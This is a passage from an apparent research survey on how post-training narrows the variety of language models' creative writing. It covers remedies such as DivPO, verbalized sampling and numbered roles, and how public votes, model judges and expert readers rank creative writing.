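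None of this shows that accurate models have to be dull. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that expert readers preferred human writing 82.7% of the time when the models worked only from prompts, but both expert and lay readers preferred the AI's writing after the models were fine-tuned on an author's books. The average quality of a model's texts also doesn't settle which model is more useful to a writer. In West and Potts's contest, the base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, but one of them won its topic outright. The chat model is the better choice for someone who wants one acceptable poem, but someone willing to read twenty bad ones may find a better poem among the base model's.

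## What restores variety, and what does it cost?

Most remedies try to make a chat model's answers more varied without making them worse. Users can get more variety by asking for a list, or by asking for another answer in the same conversation. Neither changes the model, so the next person who asks once will probably still get its usual answer. People who can retrain an open-weight model can change the first answer too. Some report large gains in variety, but in several tests the answers also became less relevant or scored worse, and human judges have checked only a few of the methods.

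### Rewording the request

As part of their critique of *Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a change of wording produces more varied metaphors. The plain request was "Write a metaphor about", followed by one of twelve topics. They chose five alternatives before testing any of them:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
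- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain, with bonus points for originality
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else

Fifteen closed models gave 50 answers to each version of the prompt on every topic. All five rewordings raised most of the embedding measures, and the poet version raised them most. The effective number of directions in which the answers spread rose from 17.4 to 28.9 for one model's answers, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. The poet version also produced the shortest answers, so extra length can't explain the gain.

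The number of ideas hardly changed. A language model labelled each answer with its core idea, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3 for the plain request and 4.0 for the poet version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the answers that the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings, so some of the extra spread may come from obscure imagery with no clear idea behind it. The study does not establish whether the new metaphors were better or worse than the old ones.

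### Asking again, or asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues compared four prompting methods as part of NoveltyBench. They collected eight answers to each of the 100 handwritten prompts from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all closed models that newer ones have since replaced. They repeated the prompt unchanged, paraphrased it each time, or added a system prompt (instructions that software places before the conversation) telling the model to be "a producer of unique answers". In the fourth method, they asked for a different answer each time and kept all the earlier ones in the conversation.

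Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. Asking again with the earlier answers in context worked much better. All three models roughly matched the variety of the eight people who answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o and Gemini scored higher than the people on cumulative utility. NoveltyBench's classifier and reward model produced these scores automatically.

This method works because a model computes each token from all the text so far. If the toy chat model has already written "river" and the user asks for a different metaphor, it has to choose among the other three. If it keeps their proportions, it will answer "thief" 50% of the time, "weaver" 30% and "tide" 20%. But its first answer is still usually "river".

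Springer and colleagues tried similar methods on open-weight chat models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The models either brainstormed ideas before writing a story or were told to write several varied stories in one conversation. Writing several together raised variety more, but the stories were still less varied than those of the base models. Larger Qwen models still wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, while variety was about the same across the Llama models.

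Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of narrowing, also proposed a remedy called verbalized sampling. The model writes several answers at once and gives a probability for each, in response to a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A program then picks one answer at random, weighted by those probabilities.

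Suppose the toy chat model lists river at 40%, thief at 25%, weaver at 20% and tide at 15%. Even if it wrote the same list every time, users would receive about 3.5 effective answers instead of 1.2, because one answer is then drawn at random according to the percentages. The model writes these percentages as text, and they may not match its real chance of giving each answer. The method also makes the model write several answers to deliver one, which adds little computation for a metaphor but a lot for a long story.

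Liu and colleagues tested whether the probabilities themselves help. They used simple questions with a fixed list of correct answers and asked for as many answers as possible, with and without probabilities. The table shows diversity coverage after 50 answers. The original verbalized sampling prompt is the version that asks for probabilities in the system prompt.

| Place of the instruction | Model | List only | List with probabilities |
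|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| In the system prompt | Llama 8B | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 68.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of four cases, but usually only a little. Where the instruction was placed mattered more, and a plain request for a list beat the original verbalized sampling prompt on both models. Liu and colleagues ran a second comparison on NoveltyBench's handwritten prompts, which include creative writing. They concluded that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain list, or worse, and left it out of their main experiments. Both comparisons scored the whole list, so they didn't test the method's last step, which is to draw one answer from the list at random.

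A third prompting method, called String Seed of Thought, has the model write a random string in its reasoning as a source of randomness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested it on Qwen3-8B. Averaged over four benchmarks, the distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) rose from 0.17 to 0.23. But the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.9 to 0.5, and accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 80% to 62%.

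### Training on rare but good answers

Preference optimisation usually pairs a model's best-scoring answer with its worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO training method and changed only the choice of pairs. Their version, DivPO, prepares the data for each request as follows:

1. The model answers the request many times.
2. A reward model scores every answer.
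3. A program measures the range from the lowest score to the highest. Answers within a set fraction of the top go into a good pool, and answers within the same fraction of the bottom go into a bad pool.
4. The program picks the rarest answer in the good pool and the most common answer in the bad pool. It can judge rarity by the model's own probability for the answer or by how often its words appear in the other answers. Alternatively, another language model can make the choice.
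5. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rare good answer to the common bad one.

Suppose the toy chat model produces these six answers, and the fraction is 25%:

| Answer | Score | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| A polished river metaphor | 9.0 | good |
| A plain river metaphor | 8.7 | good |
| A tide metaphor | 8.4 | good |
| A thief metaphor | 7.0 | neither |
| A clumsy river metaphor | 5.4 | bad |
| An unfinished sentence | 5.0 | bad |

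The scores cover a range of 4, so the good pool starts at 8.0 and the bad pool ends at 6.0. In ordinary DPO, the polished river would be the preferred answer and the unfinished sentence the rejected one, which makes rivers more likely. In DivPO, the tide is preferred and the clumsy river is rejected. Rivers become less likely even though the best one scored highest, because the value of an answer now depends on the others in the pool. A larger fraction lets rarer answers into the good pool but also lets in worse ones. At a fraction of zero, the pairs are the same as in DPO.

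Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model invented a person's first name, city of birth and job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and raising the temperature sharply lowered the quality. After DivPO, the model gave up to 30% more distinct names, cities and jobs than the original and up to 46% more than a model trained with DPO. In creative writing, they report a 74.6% increase in variety with about the same quality as standard methods. However, one of the writing tasks asked for only five keywords for a story, and a reward model judged the quality, so these results are weak evidence that readers would notice the added variety.

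*Forty Shades of Blue* also reports an independent test of DivPO on Qwen3-8B. With reasoning off, the average distance between answers rose from 0.16 to 0.27, and average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 66.2%. With reasoning on, the distance rose less, from 0.17 to 0.22, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%.

### Rewarding novelty

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed how much each pair counts in DPO. They scored the preferred answer in every pair on four qualities, each scaled from 0 to 1. Diversity is the answer's average distance from the other preferred answers to the same request. Novelty compares how widely the meanings of its words range with how widely they range in those other answers. Surprise is how unlikely the answer is according to another model, and quality is a reward model's score. Then:

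weight of a pair = a × diversity + b × novelty + c × surprise + d × quality

The developer sets the numbers a to d. A pair with a weight of 0.9 has three times the influence of a pair with a weight of 0.3.

The pairs came from people's answers to psychological tests of creativity, such as finding unusual uses for an object. The full collection has more than 200,000 answers with human ratings, and Ismayilzada and colleagues used 42,058 English pairs to train Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They report that their models beat GPT-4o, as well as versions of the same models trained with ordinary SFT or DPO, on automatic and human evaluations. The human evaluation is the stronger evidence because the automatic scores measure the same qualities that the training rewarded.

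*Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) rewards novelty in RL without a separate reward model. A frozen reference model estimates how unlikely the answer is given the request, and how easily one could guess the request from the answer. "Time is a tide" gets a high reward because it is rare but still clearly a metaphor about time. Nonsense gets a lower reward because, although it is also rare, it gives no clue to the request. The paper reports better and more original results on poetry, mathematics and the NoveltyBench tasks.

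### Teaching a chat model when to write like a base model

*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) has a base model and its chat model write answers together. The base model supplies the next token where many tokens are plausible, and the chat model supplies it where the choice is clearer, along with the punctuation and formatting. A program then puts markers around the stretches that came from the base model. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 12,000 such answers to 4,000 writing prompts. The fine-tuned model inserts the markers itself and runs without the base model. For Qwen3 32B, which has no public base model, they used answers generated with Qwen 2.5 32B.

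The table compares the original chat models with the retrained ones on short stories. The effective number of stories is the Vendi score. GPT-5 mini rated each story's relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and a reward model built on human preferences scored the writing from 1 to 10.

| Model | Effective stories | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.9 → 4.7 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
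| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.7 → 4.2 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.3 → 3.9 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.5 → 3.3 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Variety rose in all five models and the writing score in four. But relevance and the judge's coherence score fell in all five, although the paper describes the gains as coming without a loss of quality. In the same tests, creative preference optimisation raised the effective number of stories on Llama 3.1 8B from 2.9 to 3.9 but lowered relevance from 3.99 to 3.09.

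Sahu and colleagues also asked three students to compare the original and retrained Llama models. For each of 50 topics, the students saw five short stories from each model, without knowing which model wrote which set. They found the retrained model's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the second figure is not significantly different from half. On quality, the students agreed with one another less often than chance would predict, so the researchers dropped those ratings. The students therefore confirmed the gain in creativity but not the gain in variety, even though the effective number of stories had risen by more than 60%.

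The extra variety may also help a model learn. Sahu and colleagues gave the original and retrained versions of Qwen3 8B the same RL on mathematics problems, then tested both on AMC, a set of competition problems outside the training data. Before RL the two versions scored almost the same (43.2% and 42.8%). Afterwards the original scored 43.8% and the retrained version 47.8%. RL rewards answers that the model tries, so it has more to reward when the model tries more approaches. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar benefit. Its method lets a user or a training program request different correct answers, and this preserved variety during RL on mathematics and code.

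### Numbered roles

The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, also produces variety on demand. During RL, the model answers each request six times, and each time the system prompt gives it a different number, as in "You are role 1". The roles have no descriptions. The reward is:

reward = quality + gate × distance to the nearest other answer − penalties

Using the nearest answer stops five similar answers from sharing the credit for one unusual one. The gate is 1 if the answer's score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a bad answer earns nothing for being different. The threshold is the lowest score among five answers that the original model gave to the same request, plus a fraction of the gap between their average and highest scores. The penalties apply to answers that are too long, switch language or mention the role. After training, users can leave the role out to get one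 good answer, or ask under different roles to get several.

When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. When asked for a well-received book, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, while the six roles chose six different books. Four of those had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*), so the training may have replaced one habit with another.

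The table shows the automatic scores before and after training. Distance is the average over four benchmarks.

| Model | Distance between answers | Accuracy on seven tests | Quality on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.16 → 0.42 | 62.9% → 73.2% | 4.6 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.17 → 0.70 | 75.8% → 76.8% | 4.9 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning off | 0.31 → 0.39 | 46.7% → 51.9% | 4.8 → 6.2 |
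| GLM-4-9B, reasoning off | 0.33 → 0.50 | 44.9% → 60.7% | 4.1 → 2.7 |

The paper presents this as a gain in both variety and quality, but its accuracy scores come from the models without roles and its variety scores from the models with them. The accuracy scores therefore don't show that the varied answers are good. The NoveltyBench scores are for the varied answers, and those scores fell in two of the four cases.

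The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B is the most concerning case. On held-out requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection, its answers to the same request had an average similarity of only 0.09 (a distance of 0.91). Schaeffer and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.11 between answers to completely different requests. They used another embedding model, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but answers to the same request should be more alike than that. Some of Qwen's answers probably no longer addressed the request.

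Part of the gain in accuracy may also come from better formatting. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%. A score that low suggests the grading program often couldn't read the model's answers.

Removing the quality term and the gate from the reward made the model's answers the most varied of all, but its accuracy under the roles collapsed. Giving the original model numbered roles without further training produced much less variety than MoDA.

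### Keeping the base model's range from the start

All the methods above try to recover variety that post-training has removed, whereas Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss. Before pre-training, they had a language model add short tags to each passage of the training text, such as its topic, its location and the people in it. The base model learned to write tags and then a matching passage. During SFT, they trained the model to write good answers from given tags but blocked almost all changes to how it chose the tags. The finished model writes its own tags before each answer, and the software hides them from the user. In the toy case, such a model would choose "tide" as often as the base model does, then write the metaphor as well as a chat model would.

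The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch. A model judge labelled features of the stories, and the researchers measured how varied the labels were. The method prevented about 85% of the loss of variety that ordinary SFT caused in the largest model, 73% in the smallest and 56% in the middle one. Average accuracy on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests was within 1.4 percentage points of ordinary SFT's, and accuracy on GSM8K differed by about one point.

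The method's main drawback is that only a developer who trains a model from scratch can use it. When Springer and colleagues applied the same SFT to a base model without tags in its training text, its stories were hardly more varied than after ordinary SFT. The tags also take up space that would otherwise hold ordinary text. Automatic judges scored both variety and quality, and the models are too small to write well. For example, one sample story begins "Once upon a time" and then describes a soaring crime rate and a decline in the medical field.

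### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Skobelev and colleagues found that ordinary SFT can also bring a model close to human variety if the examples come from many people. They used four small chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, and the 2B and 4B versions of Qwen 3.5) and data from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a group of people by details such as age, sex and education, then gave a survey question and its options. They compared each model's collision probability with that of the real respondents in the group.

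After about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio of model to human collision probability was within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey. Training on fewer examples could reduce variety. Qwen 3.5 2B began closest to the human level, but early in training its ratio on one American survey rose to 2.2, meaning its answers had less than half as many effective choices as people's. The ratio fell back towards the human level only with more data.

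The fourth dataset held people's solutions to 2,647 programming problems. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of the programs, ignoring comments, formatting and variable names. Before fine-tuning, the two Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, and the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The typical ratios of model variety to human variety were between 0.74 and 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four models' ratios towards 1.

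They also proved a bound that explains this. The model's collision probability can differ from people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence between their distributions of answers, here averaged over people's answers. In the toy case, if people answered like the base model, the divergence would be 0.52 and the limit 0.72, while the actual difference is 0.47. If training reduced the divergence to 0.01, the difference could be at most 0.1. SFT reduces this divergence when the examples come from the people the model should resemble, so a close enough fit must also bring the model's variety close to theirs.

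However, Skobelev and colleagues worked with multiple-choice answers and short programs, and their measure of code variety doesn't show whether the programs solve the problems. For stories, a developer would need thousands of answers written by people, and such data is hard to get, as Schaeffer and colleagues found in their small pilot.

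## Who judges creative writing, and how far do the judges agree?

Members of the public, expert readers and other language models judge creative writing by AI models. They tend to agree about the strongest and weakest models, but often disagree about the models in between and about individual texts. Readers also disagree with one another, so no single score can match all of them.

### Public votes

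The best-known public vote takes place on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. Arena publishes a separate ranking for creative writing, which covered 425 models and 1.5 million votes by 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because a weak model can win often if it meets only weaker ones. Arena instead fits a rating to each model with the Bradley-Terry model, so that the ratings predict the votes as well as possible:

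chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 200 points about 76%. This table applies the formula to some of the November ratings.

| Model | Rating | Chance that the leader beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (the leader) | 1,525 | |
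| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,521 | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,446 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,408 | 66% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,266 | 82% |

By this formula, voters would prefer text from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, to the leader's about four times in ten. The gap looks larger in the rankings, where none of the open-weight models compared earlier is in the top fifteen. GLM-5 is 54th, Gemma 4 31B is 94th and gpt-oss-120B is 276th.

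Small differences in Arena ratings mean little. In March 2026 the top model had a margin of error of 18 points, based on 1,144 votes, and Arena listed its possible ranks as first to eighth. The ninth-place model had 694 votes and could have ranked anywhere from first to 29th. In November the leader's advantage over second place shrank from nine points to four in two days.

Voters may also reward the wrong things. Surge AI, which makes a rival leaderboard, argues that users often spend only a few seconds on each comparison. It says this favours confident, polished prose and hides faults that take longer to notice, such as a character who falls out of a chair that was never in the scene. It gives no data on how long voters take.

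### Private testing on Arena

Developers can also test unreleased models on Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies tested many private versions of a model and could leave the weaker versions' scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

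The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a 95% margin of error of 18 points. The highest rating will be about 18 points too high on average, by chance.

Singh and colleagues found other disadvantages for open-weight models:

- Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from Arena, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.
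- Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters without listing them as retired, and 64% of these were open-weight or fully open-source.
- Training on Arena data helped a model on similar requests. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built from Arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted its own open-weight models to Arena and thought that Arena showed one of them to voters too rarely. They disclose this in the paper.

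LMArena rejected much of the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that all developers may test several versions and that the selection bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. It also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this does not address the main problem, since a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

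Arena is right that new votes will correct a score that was high by luck. But they won't remove the advantage of learning which style voters like, because a version that suits voters' tastes will keep winning. A developer who tests plain and ornate versions of the same model learns which prose wins votes, whether or not it is the better prose.

### Models as judges

A language model can compare thousands of stories at little cost, so several creative writing benchmarks use one as the judge. One of the best known is EQ-Bench Creative Writing. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, describes the current version:

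1. The model being tested answers 32 writing prompts three times each, which gives 96 texts.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each text against a rubric, and a program turns the scores into a first rating.
3. Claude then compares the model's texts with those of models that have similar ratings. It picks a winner on each of nine criteria, such as originality, coherence and the avoidance of clichés, and uses one to five plus signs to show the size of the win.
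4. The program recalculates the ratings, giving larger wins more weight, and repeats the comparisons until the ratings settle.

The benchmark uses comparisons because rubric scores bunch together at the top. In the previous version, the judge could no longer tell the best models apart. The current version also has harder prompts, which require things that models do badly, such as humour, romance, movement through a physical space and unusual narrators.

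The benchmark's designers tried to correct for some of the judge's biases. They cut every text to 4,000 characters so that longer texts have no advantage, although the end of a long story is therefore not judged. They also penalise showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. They did not control for the judge's possible preference for its own writing, which could help other Claude models, or for phrases that language models overuse. A judge that favours those phrases would give higher scores to the prose that makes chat models sound alike.

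Lech Mazur's story benchmark uses several models as judges. Each model being tested writes 500 stories of about 400 to 500 words, and each story is assigned ten elements, including a character, an object, a setting, a motivation and a tone. In the original version, seven models graded every story on 16 questions, and the score was the average grade on a scale from 0 to 10.

In April 2026 Mazur replaced these grades with comparisons. The judges read two stories written from the same ten elements, so neither model gets an easier brief, and decide which is better and by how much. A program corrects for the judges' measured bias towards one of the two positions, then calculates a rating for each model. But Epoch AI points out that these ratings are relative, so a model's rating can change when other models join or leave the comparison, even if its stories stay the same.

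At least eleven models appear in both Mazur's ranking of April 2026 and Arena's of November 2026, though some have different reasoning settings in the two.

| Model | Mazur's judges (rank among 23) | Arena voters (rank among 425) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 145 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 7 | 155 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 128 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | 54 |
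| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 94 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 17 | 91 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 | 117 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 21 | 276 |

Both rankings put the two Claude models at the top and gpt-oss-120B at the bottom. The rank correlation is about 0.4 across all eleven models, but about −0.5 without those three, so among the middle eight, models that do better with Mazur's judges tend to do worse with Arena's voters. Eight models are too few to prove that the two groups have opposite tastes, and Arena's voters also judge many requests that aren't short stories with ten fixed elements. Still, someone choosing between GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 would find a clear gap between them on Arena, while Mazur's judges almost tie them, in adjacent places and in the opposite order.

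### Do model judges share readers' tastes?

Model judges do badly when texts have no obvious differences in quality. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, contains 1,800 pairs of texts in eight creative genres, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers matched the two texts in each pair for correctness and length, and people chose the one they preferred. Model judges picked the same text 53.9% of the time and the reward models commonly used in training did so 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

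These pairs are harder than most, because in ordinary comparisons one text is often plainly worse. A weak judge can still be useful over many comparisons. If one model always writes the better story and the judge recognises this 53.9% of the time, that model has about a 96% chance of winning most of 500 independent comparisons. This works only if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge consistently favours something that readers dislike, more comparisons make the wrong result more certain.

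Surge AI accuses EQ-Bench of this kind of consistent error. It says the benchmark's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than guessing. It also says many leading AI companies have found that the scores correlate negatively with good writing. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the claim and doesn't say how many comparisons the 43% figure covers. The phrase "as little as" suggests that 43% was the worst of several results.

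In one of its examples, the prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model ranked second on EQ-Bench used four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended its story years after college. Several expert writers all preferred a story by Gemini 3 Flash. The EQ-Bench judge scored the overwritten story higher on seven of the nine criteria, including coherence and following instructions. It scored Gemini's story higher on the two that penalise verbosity and poetic excess, so it detected the fault, but the other seven criteria outweighed those two.

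This example shows how a rubric with separate criteria can fail. Too many metaphors can raise a story's scores for originality, atmosphere and character, while only a couple of criteria penalize them. A reader who finds the story unbearable can reject it for that reason alone.

Model judges have done better on more practical tasks. Tan and colleagues had people rank 30 solutions to practical problems by novelty, and a model judge's ranking correlated at 0.80 with the majority view. It is probably easier to compare how unusual two ways of using a rope are than to compare the originality of two stories.

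### Expert readers

Expert readers are slower and more expensive than voters or models, so tests that use them are small or come from companies that can pay for them. Surge AI's leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, uses more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers. The writers scored each text on overall quality and eight specific qualities, then explained their choices.

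The experts ranked Gemini 3 Flash first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Arena's November ranking puts Gemini 3 Pro 14th, Claude Opus 4.5 27th and Gemini 3 Flash 35th. All three are still in the top tenth of Arena's list, so the experts and the public agree that these models write well.

The experts' comments on the open-weight models fit the distinction between variety and accuracy. Surge AI summarised Qwen3 as often the most original model, but also the most likely to make factual errors and force its humour. It described Llama 4 Maverick as wordy and generic, and Kimi K2 as competent at business writing but strained in fiction. An average score would not distinguish a model that is always dull from one that alternates between striking and bad.

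Surge AI doesn't report how often its experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking would change with a different panel. The comparison with EQ-Bench is also hard to interpret, because disagreement among the experts would limit how closely any judge could match them.

Some researchers break the judgement into smaller questions to make experts more consistent. They start from the Torrance tests, which are psychological tests that measure people's creativity by the number, range, originality and detail of their ideas. *Art or Artifice?* (2024), by Chakrabarty and colleagues, adapts these to fiction as 14 yes-or-no tests of a story. Ten expert writers applied them to 48 stories, some by professional authors and the rest by language models that are now outdated. The models' stories passed between a third and a tenth as many tests as the professionals' stories. The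 researchers also had language models apply the 14 tests, and none of the models' answers correlated positively with the experts'.

Tan and colleagues think two of the Torrance scores, the number of ideas and the amount of detail, transfer poorly to language models. A person who lists thirty ideas has shown some ability, but a model can produce more ideas or more detail whenever a user asks. Tan and colleagues therefore keep only the scores for originality and range of ideas.

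Another approach is to record how experts edit text instead of which text they prefer. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses 1,282 paragraphs written by a model and then edited by an expert, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers treat every edited version as better than the original and train reward models on the pairs. These models learn to recognise faults that editors fix, but editing can only improve an existing idea. An editor can cut the clichés from a story about a lighthouse keeper without addressing the model's habit of writing about lighthouse keepers.

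Experts' preferences also don't represent those of all readers. Readers without their training favoured the AI passages in the comparison described earlier, so a developer has to decide which group the model is for before choosing the judges.

### How far readers differ

Most collections of human preferences have only a few ratings for each text, which is too few to show whether readers agree. *Artificial Hivemind* is an exception. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings of answers to 50 open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item:

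- For 15 answers to each request, people rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings.
- For 10 pairs of answers to each request, people said which answer they preferred and how strongly, which gave 12,500 ratings.

People often disagreed about which answer was better. For some pairs, the 25 judgements were spread almost evenly across all the options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.

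An average hides disagreement between judges. If 25 people all find a story mediocre and rate it 3, its average is 3. A story that twelve people rate 1, twelve rate 5 and one rates 3 has the same average, though nearly half its readers love it and nearly half hate it. A benchmark that reports only averages scores the two stories equally, and a developer who trains on comparisons between them has no reason to prefer the one that some readers love.

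*Artificial Hivemind* also tests how closely models' scores follow people's average ratings. The researchers scored the answers with 56 language models, six leading reward models and four model judges, including GPT-4o. To find disputed pairs of answers, they calculated disagreement as 1 minus the share of people who preferred the more popular answer, minus half the share who called a tie. Disagreement is 0 if everyone chooses the same answer. If 12 people prefer one answer, 9 prefer the other and 4 call a tie, it is 1 − 12/25 − 2/25 = 0.44.

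The models' scores matched people's ratings less well on the items with the most disagreement and on those where people thought the answers were about equally good. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated for open-ended requests, where several answers may deserve the same score. A reward model with this fault would reduce the variety of answers from any model trained on its scores.

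Some of the drop in agreement would happen with any judge. When researchers keep only answers of similar quality, correlations fall because there is less difference to detect. Disputed items also have less certain averages. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 25 has a standard error of 0.1, but with a standard deviation of 2 the standard error is 0.4. So the drop is real, but it doesn't show by itself that models judge disputed texts worse than another reader would. A fairer test would measure how well one person's ratings predict the average of the other 24, and compare each model with that person.

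### Judging one text at a time

Almost all of these judges look at one text or one pair of texts, so they can't notice that a model has written the same story for everyone. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern criticised the benchmarks of 2024 for neither measuring nor penalising mode collapse. NoveltyBench has since filled part of the gap. EQ-Bench also publishes a separate measure of how often a model repeats words and phrases across its texts.

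The effect is visible when Arena's creative writing ranks are set beside NoveltyBench's counts for the same small and large models.

| Model | Arena rank in creative writing | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 258 | 3.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 299 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 351 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 240 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 267 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 353 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 370 | 5.10 |
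| Llama 3.2 1B | 406 | 6.74 |

The less varied a Gemma model's text is, the higher voters rank the model, and the Llama models nearly follow the same pattern. The larger models probably write better individual texts, and voters never see the repetition.

People can judge variety when asked. Tan and colleagues had three people compare pairs of models on 50 practical problems and choose the model with the wider range of ideas. They measured how well automatic scores matched the majority's choices using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their entropy measure scored 0.56, embedding similarity 0.49, and measures based on wording between 0.34 and 0.37.

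## What must be held fixed for a fair creative comparison?

Two teams can download the same open-weight models, use the same judge, make no mistakes, and still rank the models differently. Each team has to choose how to sample tokens, how to word the request, how long the texts should be, and which software runs the model. Some of these choices move every model's score by a similar amount, but others help one model more than another and can change the ranking.

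### Shared settings or each developer's defaults

A team can run every model at the same sampling settings, or run each at the settings its developer recommends, which differ between models. *AIDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, lists a temperature of 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.6 for the Turbo preview of Kimi K2. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20.

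Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, argue for comparing models at their default temperatures. The same temperature affects different models differently, so sharing one is not equal treatment, and most users get the defaults. But a default also reflects the developer's guess about what users want. If a developer recommends 0.6 to keep answers reliable, the model will look less varied than its weights allow. A shared temperature has a similar problem, because it will suit some models better than others. The shared 0.6 that Karouzos and colleagues chose, for example, made their base model less varied.

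Using the same sampler settings doesn't fully match the conditions either. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested 22 sampler settings at seven temperatures on eight models, forcing each text to run to about 8,000 tokens. Across 133 combinations, judged quality tended to be lower when a setting typically allowed more tokens at each step (a rank correlation of −0.77), whichever method excluded the other tokens. The same top-p allows more tokens in a model with flatter probabilities, so two models at a top-p of 0.95 may be choosing from quite different numbers of tokens.

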